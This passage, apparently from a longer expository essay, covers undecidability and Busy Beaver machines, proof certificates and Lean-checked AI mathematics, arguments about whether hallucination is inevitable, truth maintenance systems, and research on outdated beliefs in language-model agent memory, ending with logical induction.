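One of them, called Antihydra, halts if and only if the number of odd terms in a certain sequence ever becomes more than twice the number of even terms. The sequence starts at 8. If a term x is even, the next one is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next one is (3x − 1)/2. The first ten terms are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303, and seven of them are even. If later terms are even or odd as though at random, the probability that the machine ever halts is about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, but nobody has proved that it never halts. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

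Another unsettled machine might halt after an enormous number of steps. The six-state record holder runs for more steps than a tower of exponents can conveniently express, so simulating such a machine step by step is infeasible.

Machines with more states can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would require settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that this machine runs forever, so it can't prove the value of S(748) either.

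Blanchard and colleagues predict, not entirely seriously, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Both values have since been proved, so failure to settle a question with current methods is weak evidence that it can't be settled.

A few hard machines can keep the collaboration from finding S(6), because it has to determine whether each of them halts. They matter less to an agent that needs to know whether one particular machine halts, since it will usually get an answer and can return "unknown" in the rare cases where it doesn't.

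### Proofs as certificates

A *certificate* is a record that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. A proof is a certificate that a sentence follows from the premises. An interpretation that makes all the premises true is a certificate that they are consistent, if a program can check it. No computable function limits the length of the shortest proof, so nobody can say in advance how long the search will take. But the time to check a finished proof usually depends mainly on its length.

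The Busy Beaver proof uses this difference. For the two methods based on automata, other programs found 40 suitable sets, which the proof includes. Coq only checks that each set includes the starting situation, is closed under the machine's instructions and excludes halting. The programs that found the sets could have had errors without affecting the result.

An agent can find a proof by an unreliable method, such as a language model's guess, as long as a reliable checker tests the result. If the agent stores the proof with the belief, it can check the proof again later instead of relying on a note that it once had a proof.

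An answer of "unknown" has no checkable proof. An agent can record how long it searched and which methods it used, so that it doesn't repeat the search, but the record doesn't support answering "yes" or "no".

### AI-generated mathematics and Lean

AI systems now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that it was hard to establish whether such proofs were correct without expert review. By August, OpenAI had announced results on long-standing open problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said the model had also formalized each argument in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). These formal proofs partly substitute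 for expert review.

A much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model followed on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and that many, but not all, of the proofs had Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

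The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. We would expect this, since a proof assistant rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign. But we can't infer much about the error rate in the rest from three withdrawals in one day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, and he is most concerned about those without Lean versions.

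A Lean proof leaves several things unchecked. One is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone intends to state Goldbach's conjecture but writes:

"For every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p + q = n, then p and q are prime."

This statement looks like the conjecture but is trivially true, because any p and q that do not add up to n satisfy it. Lean would accept a short proof. The correct statement has "p + q = n *and* p and q are prime", and only a reader who knows what the conjecture means can notice the difference.

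The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

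On the Lean leaderboard, a public benchmark for AI provers, organisers review each new problem before adding it, and a program checks the submitted solutions. This works because one review of a problem's statement covers every proof submitted for it. The top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems.

A certificate also does not show that a result is new or interesting. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant.

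A certificate shows that a belief follows from certain premises. For an agent's beliefs, the most important gap is that it doesn't show whether those premises are true. It also doesn't show whether anything else in the store counts against the belief, so a checker would accept both of the conflicting proofs about who built pump 12.

### Language models without a checker

Termination is a good test of what language models can do without certificates, because the question is undecidable in general but the correct answers to the competition's problems are known. Sultan and colleagues gave five models all 2,328 problems and asked them to predict whether each program always stops. If a model predicted that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless run, which a separate tool then tested.

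The predictions were often right. With several attempts at each problem, the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition. But when GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program could run forever, its description of an endless run passed the test only 41.4% of the time, and Claude's passed 40.7% of the time. Formatting errors were rarely the cause, and GPT-5 made none. Its descriptions failed because the runs did not work.

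A prediction can be right even if its description fails, and it may still be useful. But a user who sees only the prediction can't tell whether it is right. The competition doesn't ask for a proof when a model predicts that a program always stops, so on those problems, about two-thirds of the total, the scores measure only whether the prediction was right.

A system without an outside checker can still compare several answers from the same model. Sultan and colleagues drew ten answers to each problem and accepted a result only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". Under the competition's scoring, this raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from −5,145 to 546, and that of Qwen3-32B from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 gained least, probably because its answers were already consistent.

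The improvement came with fewer definite answers. Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" in 2% of cases by itself, but requiring agreement raised the share to 23%. When Sultan and colleagues instead used a measure that counts "unknown" as a mistake, most of the models did worse with voting.

Voting works well against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has a 20% chance of being wrong each time, and its errors are independent, all ten answers will be wrong only about once in 10 million cases. But if the model consistently misreads a loop, it will give the same wrong answer ten times. Agreement shows only that the model would probably give the same answer again. A checker that tests the endless run step by step does not rely on the model's reading of the loop, so it can catch consistent errors that voting misses.

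### Are false answers inevitable?

Some researchers claim that undecidability guarantees that language models will always give false answers, or "hallucinate". Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for this with a construction like the one in the halting proof. In outline, it works as follows:

1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
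2. For each i, define the correct answer to sᵢ as something different from the output of hᵢ.
3. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

We can make each model wrong infinitely often by defining the correct answer to sᵢ so that it differs from the outputs of all models h₀ to hᵢ. For example, h₃ is then wrong about s₃ and every later input.

The construction defines the correct answers by making them differ from the models' answers, so they needn't be answers to any question that people ask. The halting problem avoids this objection because its correct answers do not depend on any list of models. A program that answers every halting question with "yes" or "no" must be wrong infinitely often, because a table could correct finitely many mistakes, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem.

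But a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out. A program that looks up verified facts in a table, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never gives a false answer. A more useful system could let a language model propose any answer but release only those for which a checker has accepted a proof. If the checker is sound and the formal statements correctly express the questions, every released answer follows from the premises.

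The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as a hallucination. In the construction above, "I don't know" counts as an error because it differs from the answer we defined as correct, even though it asserts nothing false. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) makes this choice explicitly. One of its examples asks a model to generate a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces would be wrong, and the paper treats refusal as a failure to complete the task. Refusal is a failure, but it does not mislead the user.

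Undecidability guarantees that any program that always finishes will fail on infinitely many halting questions, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. The sound checkers from earlier sections, including the accurate system in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, fail only by giving no answer.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one remedy over another. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from it that models can't fully correct themselves and need outside help, such as document retrieval. But a model combined with a retrieval program is also a computable system, so the theorem applies to the combination too. Outside help is useful if it adds information or catches mistakes that the model would repeat, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

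A system's false answers may be rare even if there are infinitely many of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but denies that it prevents a low error rate. Similarly, the hard programs in Hamkins and Miasnikov's result are infinite in number but make up a vanishing share of all programs. A low average error rate is reassuring only if users ask questions like those included in the average. Someone looking for the longest-running machine, for example, would encounter one of the rare hard programs.

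Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to incentives. Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better by guessing. In the termination competition, an answer lowers the expected score if it has less than about a 94% chance of being right. When an OpenAI model attempted the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it gave no answer to the sixth, and Scientific American presented this as a major step towards reducing false answers. Under the usual scoring, giving no answer would have earned no more than a wrong proof. However, one unanswered problem is little evidence of how reliably a model abstains.

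## Recording what a belief depends on

An agent cannot always determine whether anything could invalidate a belief, but it can ask the easier question of whether any of the belief's recorded dependencies have changed. This requires a dependency record that lists the premises and assumptions behind the belief. When one of these changes, the agent follows the links to the beliefs that depend on it.

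This check always ends because the number of links is finite. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies the method to conversations with language models. Once the record exists, the time to retract a statement grows linearly with the number of recorded arguments and links.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle developed the first general-purpose program of this kind at MIT in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintained beliefs for other programs. The other program, the problem solver, draws the inferences, while the truth maintenance system records them and determines which beliefs still have support. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle 1979) explains that reasoning programs need such a module because they have to make assumptions to act, and revise their beliefs when discoveries contradict those assumptions.

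The system labels each belief IN if it currently accepts the belief and OUT if it doesn't. OUT does not mean false. A belief p and its negation "not p" have separate labels, and both are OUT when the system has no reason to believe either.

A belief can have several justifications, each consisting of two lists of beliefs, an in-list and an out-list. A justification holds if every belief on its in-list is labeled IN and every belief on its out-list is labeled OUT. A belief is IN if at least one of its justifications holds. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which always holds.

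The table shows five beliefs about pump 12 and how their labels change. First, a work log entry lists pump 12 as a replacement for an older pump. Then a technician measures pump 12's seal. Finally, someone finds that the entry was about pump 21 and withdraws it.

| Belief | In-list | Out-list | Start | Log entry arrives | Seal measured | Log entry withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pump 12 stands in hall 3 | – | – | IN | IN | IN | IN |
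| 2. Pump 12 is a replacement | no justification yet | | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| 3. Harlan built pump 12 | 1 | 2 | IN | OUT | OUT | IN |
| 4. Pump 12 takes 40 mm seals | 3 | – | IN | OUT | IN | IN |
| 5. The storeroom has seals for pump 12 | 4 | – | IN | OUT | IN | IN |

When the log entry arrives, it gives belief 2 a justification. The system then updates the labels in three steps:

1. Remove the labels of belief 2 and of every belief that depends on it, directly or through other beliefs. These are beliefs 3, 4 and 5.
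2. Label a belief IN as soon as the labels already assigned show that one of its justifications holds, and OUT as soon as they show that none can.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more labels follow.

Belief 2 is now IN, so the only justification for belief 3 fails. Belief 4 loses its support because belief 3 is OUT, and belief 5 loses its support because belief 4 is OUT. The system never has to examine belief 1, which doesn't depend on the change.

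The technician's measurement gives belief 4 a second justification, so beliefs 4 and 5 return even though belief 3 is still OUT. When someone withdraws the log entry, belief 3 returns too. The problem solver doesn't have to derive it again, because its justification is still in the record.

Removing the labels first prevents beliefs from staying IN only because they support each other. Suppose belief 4 also had a justification from belief 5, on the grounds that all the seals in the storeroom are 40 mm. If the system left the old labels in place and checked each belief in turn, beliefs 4 and 5 would keep each other IN after belief 3 went OUT. With the labels removed, neither gets a label in step 2, and the system then labels both OUT, as it does any group of beliefs with only circular support.

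Circles that pass through out-lists are harder to label. If "Harlan built it" and "Brandt built it" are on each other's out-lists, two labellings are possible, like the two extensions of the corresponding default theory. A belief on its own out-list may have no consistent labelling. As with OSCAR's inference graph, a program can always find which labellings are consistent, if any, by trying them all.

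The system can also follow the links backwards, from any belief to the assumptions that support it, as Doyle (1977) explained in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*. Suppose that, after the log entry is gone, a technician reads the name "Brandt" on pump 12, and the problem solver reports that this contradicts belief 3. The system finds that belief 3 rests on the assumption that pump 12 is not a replacement, and it removes the contradiction by labelling belief 2 IN. This repair may be wrong, because the mistake could be in belief 1, which the system entered as a premise and so doesn't treat as an assumption to give up.

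### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system has one set of labels at a time, so comparing two possibilities means relabelling beliefs with each switch between them. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) avoids this by storing, for each belief, the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

We can apply his method to the four conflicting entries about pump 12, treating each as an assumption:

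- a: Harlan built every pump in hall 3.
- b: Harlan built no pumps after 2009.
- c: Pump 12 stands in hall 3.
- d: Pump 12 dates from 2015.

The problem solver derives "Harlan built pump 12" from a and c, so the system stores the set {a, c} with that belief. It stores {b, d} with "Harlan did not build pump 12". The two beliefs contradict each other, so the system combines their sets and records {a, b, c, d} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true.

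To find out what follows if entry d is wrong, the system looks for stored sets that use only entries from a, b and c. It finds {a, c}, so Harlan built the pump. If entry a is wrong instead, it finds {b, d}, so he did not. Neither search changes any stored set.

The disadvantage is that the number of sets of assumptions can grow exponentially. If a conclusion needs ten intermediate steps, and each step can rest on either of two assumptions of its own, the conclusion has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets.

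De Kleer's basic system also has no out-lists. An agent that uses it has to record "pump 12 is not a replacement" as an ordinary assumption and drop it if the log entry arrives. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for research tasks. Its record is even simpler, with neither out-lists nor nogoods. That record is enough to retract a result when someone rejects its evidence, but it can't represent that a result holds *unless* something else becomes known.

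### Conditions that nobody recorded

A truth maintenance system misses every invalidation condition that nobody recorded. Belief 5, that the storeroom has seals for pump 12, lists only belief 4 as a dependency, but it also depends on 40 mm seals being on the shelf. If a technician uses the last one, belief 5 stays IN, even if the inventory file in the same store now shows a stock of zero, because no link connects the file to the belief.

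The system can also miss conflicts between beliefs that it has recorded correctly. If the problem solver never derives "Harlan did not build pump 12" from entries b and d, the system has no contradiction to trace. An unchanged label therefore shows only that no *recorded* reason for the belief has failed.

A designer can't solve this problem by writing longer lists, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained in the late 1970s. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has oars. But the oars must also be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. However many conditions we list, someone can think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

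We could write each condition about the boat in propositional logic, where every check ends, but the list would still be incomplete. The difficulty therefore isn't a lack of expressive power in the language. A longer list would also make the rule harder to use if the agent had to confirm every condition before using the boat.

McCarthy proposed replacing the list with one general condition, that the boat works unless something about it is abnormal. In Doyle's system, "something is wrong with this boat" would be the only item on the out-list, and each known problem would be a justification for it. People can then add a new problem without rewriting the rule. But something still has to connect a new fact, such as "the river froze last night", to that condition. McCarthy's method for reasoning with such rules, *circumscription*, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. In first-order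 logic, working out what follows from this assumption is undecidable, as it is in default logic.

A complete record would also not guarantee that a belief is true. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that even a message from a verified sender may contain false information. But a record can show when claims that seem to support each other independently come from the same source. The paper counts two claims as independent only if they share no original sources, so three notes that an agent wrote from the same email count as one source.

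### Records for language-model agents

In Doyle's design, the problem solver reports the premises it used for each inference. A language model that writes "the user prefers morning meetings" into a memory file doesn't automatically report what it based that belief on. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) identifies the lack of this record as the obstacle to using the classical methods on collections of facts built by AI agents, and claims that rerunning the model cannot recover the record.

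When a source is withdrawn, its facts need to be deleted along with any summaries the agent wrote from them. In one test in *Keep Your Receipts*, a cleanup that missed this derived material reduced the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%. With a stored "receipt" for each item, removing a source from a collection of 24,381 items took between 1 and 21 milliseconds and required no model calls.

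Some systems ask a language model to write the links. In He and Yu's *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), each belief consists of its content, a time, and the evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it. After an agent acts, the system selects the parts of its context that were causally relevant and stores them as the justification. The rest of the design relies on these links being accurate. If the selection leaves out a relevant premise, a later change to that premise will not reach the belief.

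*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) adapts Doyle's method to the shared knowledge of an organisation. Updating the labels visits each item at most once. But assumptions without evidence stay outside the network of links until a separate step makes them explicit, so changes to them don't spread before then.

### Version stamps

Recording what a belief depends on is easiest when the belief comes from a database that can report its own changes. Wu and Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, studied agents that send requests to a server and learn from its error messages. For example, a payment server may reject a request and reply that the request needs the promotional code SUMMERSALE25. The agent stores this fix to get the next request right the first time. If the company later replaces the code with WINTERLAUNCH26,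 the stored fix becomes wrong.

Under an *invalidation contract*, the server labels each suggested fix with the table it came from and lists the current version of every table in each reply. The agent stores that table's version with the fix. If a later reply shows a different version, the agent can detect that the table has changed.

The agent then has to decide which fixes to discard. With table-level invalidation, it discards every fix that came from the changed table. With row-level invalidation, the server also reports which rows changed, and the agent discards only the fixes that came from those rows.

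Wu and Canedo compared these methods using seven models and 9,432 episodes, each a single task. Most runs on the payment server had 36 episodes. After the 11th, the server changed the promotional code, so exactly one stored fix was wrong. After the 23rd, it changed the version of another table without making any stored fix wrong. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

| Invalidation | Requests needing the new code, right first time | Payment requests after the harmless update, right first time | Share of discarded fixes that were wrong |
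|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 66.7% | – |
| Whole table | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Changed row only | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

Table-level invalidation removed the wrong fix but also three good ones. On four of the seven models, it reduced first-time success on the unaffected payment requests from 66.7% to 0%, and row-level invalidation restored it. The abstract gives 0% for five models, but the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was already at 0% without any invalidation. These figures are rough estimates, based on only nine episodes per model.

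The first column leaves out the first request after each change. The agent learns about the change only from the server's reply, so it still sends the old code once, however good its records are.

A correct memory doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Claude Sonnet 5 discarded exactly the fix it should have, but it applied the stored code in at most 11.1% of the cases where it should have. Wu and Canedo attribute this to the model's tendency not to add a field that the original request didn't contain. It was much more likely to change the value of an existing field.

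The contract's development gives a small example of the qualification problem. Its first version recorded one table for each fix. But a payment fix can depend on two tables, one that classifies payment methods and one that names a replacement, so a later version lists both. The fix also depends on the rule that connects the tables, which can change while their contents stay the same, so another version adds a fingerprint of the rules. Wu and Canedo wrote both test servers themselves, but a commercial server may have dependencies that its operators have never listed. The agent also has to trust the version stamps. If a server changes a table without updating its version, the agent may keep a wrong fix indefinitely.

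### Beliefs undermined without being contradicted

People don't attach version stamps to what they tell an assistant. Suppose a user says she cycles to work every day, and months later writes that she broke her leg yesterday. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan her commute around a bicycle.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test from 400 cases of this kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In half of them, the new message changes the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, it changes a different fact that the old belief depends on, as with the broken leg. Each case has three questions:

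- One asks directly whether the old belief still holds.
- One takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- One asks for help that depends on the current situation, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the answers right. When a different fact had changed, its average fell to 46%. It recognised 69% of these outdated beliefs when asked directly, but rejected only 14% of the requests based on them.

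Some of the expected answers are matters of judgement. In one case, a user says he lives in Portland and later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into his boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that he no longer lives in Portland, though he might be on holiday. The new message is a defeater for the old belief, but the two messages don't contradict each other, so a proof checker would not find a conflict.

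Chao and colleagues also used a memory program called LightMem to examine why such programs fail. When the new message arrived, LightMem retrieved the old belief in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of the retrieved beliefs as needing an update. It therefore stored the new message alongside the old belief without marking the old belief as outdated. Later, even when it retrieved the new message, it failed 78.6% of the requests that depended on the current situation. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour.

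Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, checks what a new message changes when it stores the message. It looks for older beliefs about related parts of the user's life and uses a language model to keep each one, replace it or mark it as outdated or uncertain. CUPMem scored 68.0% using GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 8.7% by itself. The model is the same, so most of the improvement must come from how CUPMem maintains its memory. However, it scored only 32% on requests that depended on the current situation when the same fact had changed, and 43% when a different one had.

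### Suspected and confirmed invalidation

Comparing every new message with every old belief would take a lot of computation, and a model that does so quickly may mistake two statements on the same subject for a conflict. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for possible conflicts from the decision about whether they are real.

Their system is for teams of AI agents in which one agent leaves and later returns. For example, an agent may have saved a travel plan before its teammates booked a different hotel. When it returns, TRACE first uses any recorded links, such as a note that the new booking replaces the old one. For changes without such a link, it works in two stages:

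1. A broad scan looks for events during the absence that *might* undermine a saved belief. These are suspected invalidations.
2. A verifier receives each suspected pair, along with its sources, and decides whether the event really rules out using the belief for the present task. Only then does TRACE treat the invalidation as confirmed.

False alarms from the scan are tolerable because the verifier may reject them, but the scan must not miss many real conflicts, because the verifier checks only what the scan flags. This resembles an unreliable proof search followed by a checker, except that the verifier has no formal proof to check and its judgement can be wrong.

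Xiong and colleagues adapted the harder half of STALE to this setting. With a Qwen model, TRACE answered 52.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the best of five simpler methods. Its score fell by 25.8 percentage points without the two-stage check. With Gemini 3 Flash, TRACE scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best simpler method. These scores can't be compared directly with the original STALE scores because the task was different.

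TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the less token-intensive methods. In a separate test on part of the data, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. On another benchmark, where messages state explicitly that one fact replaces another, TRACE did not consistently improve results. Its two-stage check is useful mainly where nobody has recorded the link between the facts.

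### Missing change notices

An agent may also have a perfect dependency record but never learn that something it lists has changed. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing such changes in *Many Steps into One*. They gave five small open models questions that took two to four steps to answer from a database, and let the system store the results so that later questions took only one step. They made 24 changes to the facts during each run.

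When every change came with a notice, their full system gave no stale answers, which they define as wrong answers from a stored result that was originally right. They then withheld some notices. The table shows the number of stale answers per 10,000 questions.

| Changes announced | Notices alone | Notices and a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The detector checks a random 10% of the answers for a rise in the error rate, without looking for the cause of a change. The difficult part is deciding how much a failure should count. Suppose a stored result is wrong 5% of the time while it is current and 25% of the time after a change. A failure is then 5 times as likely after the change as before it, and a success is about 0.79 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and −0.24, so it should take about seven successes to offset one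 failure.

The detector therefore keeps a score that rises by 7 after a failure and falls by 1 after a success, but never goes below 0. While the result is current, the score changes by an average of 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.6 per check, so it stays low. After the change, the average is 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 × 1 = +1, so the score climbs until it reaches a threshold and the system discards the result. If failures and successes counted equally, the average after the change would be 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the score would usually stay low even though a quarter of the answers were wrong.

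Many agent memories count them equally. In one comparison, counters modelled on two published systems left about half of 156 outdated results in use at the end of the run, while the weighted detector left 2%.

The detector partly avoids the qualification problem, because it can notice that a stored result has started to fail without having a list of possible reasons. But it needs a reliable way to check answers, such as a database or a software test, and it reacts only after some answers have been wrong. An assistant usually has no such way to check its belief that a user cycles to work.

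### Which failures come from undecidability

Few of the failures in these experiments involve undecidability. Comparing two version numbers is a trivial computation. An agent that never receives a notice lacks information that more reasoning time would not supply. When LightMem retrieves both the cycling habit and the broken leg but still suggests a bicycle, it has already retrieved the relevant evidence, and people can see at once that a broken leg rules out cycling.

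A practical way to identify the cause of a failure is to ask what would fix it. The record was at fault if adding the missing link or sending the missing notice fixes the failure, and the model was at fault if a better model avoids it given the same evidence. The conflict between the four pump entries is a third case. A short, decidable check would find it, so an agent that misses it didn't run the check.

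Undecidability causes a different kind of failure. Suppose an agent uses Doyle's system to store the belief "this machine never stops", with "this machine stops" on its out-list. Like OSCAR, the agent may hold the correct belief forever without learning that it will never have to withdraw it. Recording more dependencies would not help, because the only condition that could make the belief false is already on the out-list.

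## Assigning probabilities to statements that cannot be settled

Doyle's system labels the belief "this machine never stops" either IN or OUT, and the label is the same whether the machine has run for a second or a year. An agent that assigned the belief a probability could raise it as the machine kept running, and could weigh it against the harm a mistake would do. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to agents that already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

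### The problem of logical omniscience

In probability theory, if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every statement entails every valid sentence, so every valid sentence has probability 1. Similarly, an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem.

Suppose such an agent considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The axioms either prove or refute this claim, so the agent must give it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. But the sensible estimate for an agent that hasn't calculated the digit is about 10%, which breaks the rules. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*, which the statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950.

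No program could follow the rules of probability for all of arithmetic. If one did, we could go through every arithmetical sentence in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. The list would be consistent, contain the axioms and settle every arithmetical question. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, implies that no program can produce such a list.

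The usual argument for following the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument assumes a bookmaker who knows all the relevant logic. Suppose the agent sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if a digit it has not calculated is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit knows whether to buy the ticket. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the agent would have to do every calculation first. A weaker requirement is that no bookmaker with limited computing power can keep winning.

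### Prices and traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this weaker requirement into a theory. A *logical inductor* is a program that sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 75%.

A second program, the *deductive process*, publishes a growing list of proven sentences. On day n, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

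A *trader* is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, given the day's prices and all earlier ones. Its running time on day n can grow at most polynomially with n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every labelling of sentences as true or false that agrees with the published list and with propositional logic. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no trader exploits them.

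Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked about $10, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents.

Traders can also correct the prices of sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ, and φ is priced at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. One share of each costs 50 cents together, but the pair is worth at least $1 under every assignment of truth values that agrees with the proof.

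### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by describing one. Each day, it takes four steps:

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program exceeds its limit, it makes no trade that day. This list includes every trader, and nobody has to test which programs are fast enough. On day n, use the first n entries.
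2. **Cap their losses.** Make a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget under some labelling that agrees with the published list.
3. **Combine them.** Multiply the trades of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and add everything up. The combined trader can never lose more than $2.
4. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from the day's trades under any labelling.

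In the last step, the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades, but suitable prices exist. Suitable prices are ones that stay the same under a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. If the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is such a set of prices. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1, sells only at $0, or doesn't trade, so it can't profit. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices that are close enough.

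Traders therefore may not switch suddenly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold. They have to change their orders gradually.

The combined trader's gains add up to less than $1, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. If any single trader could exploit the prices, one of its versions with a budget could too. The combined trader would then also gain without limit, since all the other versions together can lose at most $2. But its gains stay below $1, so no trader exploits the prices.

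### Which machines will stop?

Suppose a program can quickly write out the descriptions of a series of machines, one for each day. Running the machines may take any amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about the prices:

- If every machine in the series stops, the price of "machine n stops" on day n approaches 1 as n increases.
- If the axioms prove of every machine that it never stops, the price of "machine n stops" on day n approaches 0.
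- If no machine in the series stops, whether or not the axioms prove this, the price of "machine n stops within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0 for every computable function f.

A program that set every price at $1 would satisfy the first theorem alone, but it would fail the other two.

Goldbach's conjecture provides an example. Let machine n search for two primes that add up to 2n + 2, stop if it finds them and search forever if there are none. Let G be the machine that checks every even number in turn and stops only at a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is true but doesn't follow from the axioms, and the deductive process proves "machine n stops" on day n². The prices in this table are invented to illustrate the theorems:

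| Day n | Machines proved to stop | Price of "machine n stops" | Price of "G stops within 2ⁿ steps" | Price of "G stops" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $0.80 | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | $0.92 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $0.99 | $0.02 | $0.12 |
| Limit | All | $1 | $0 | $0.10 |

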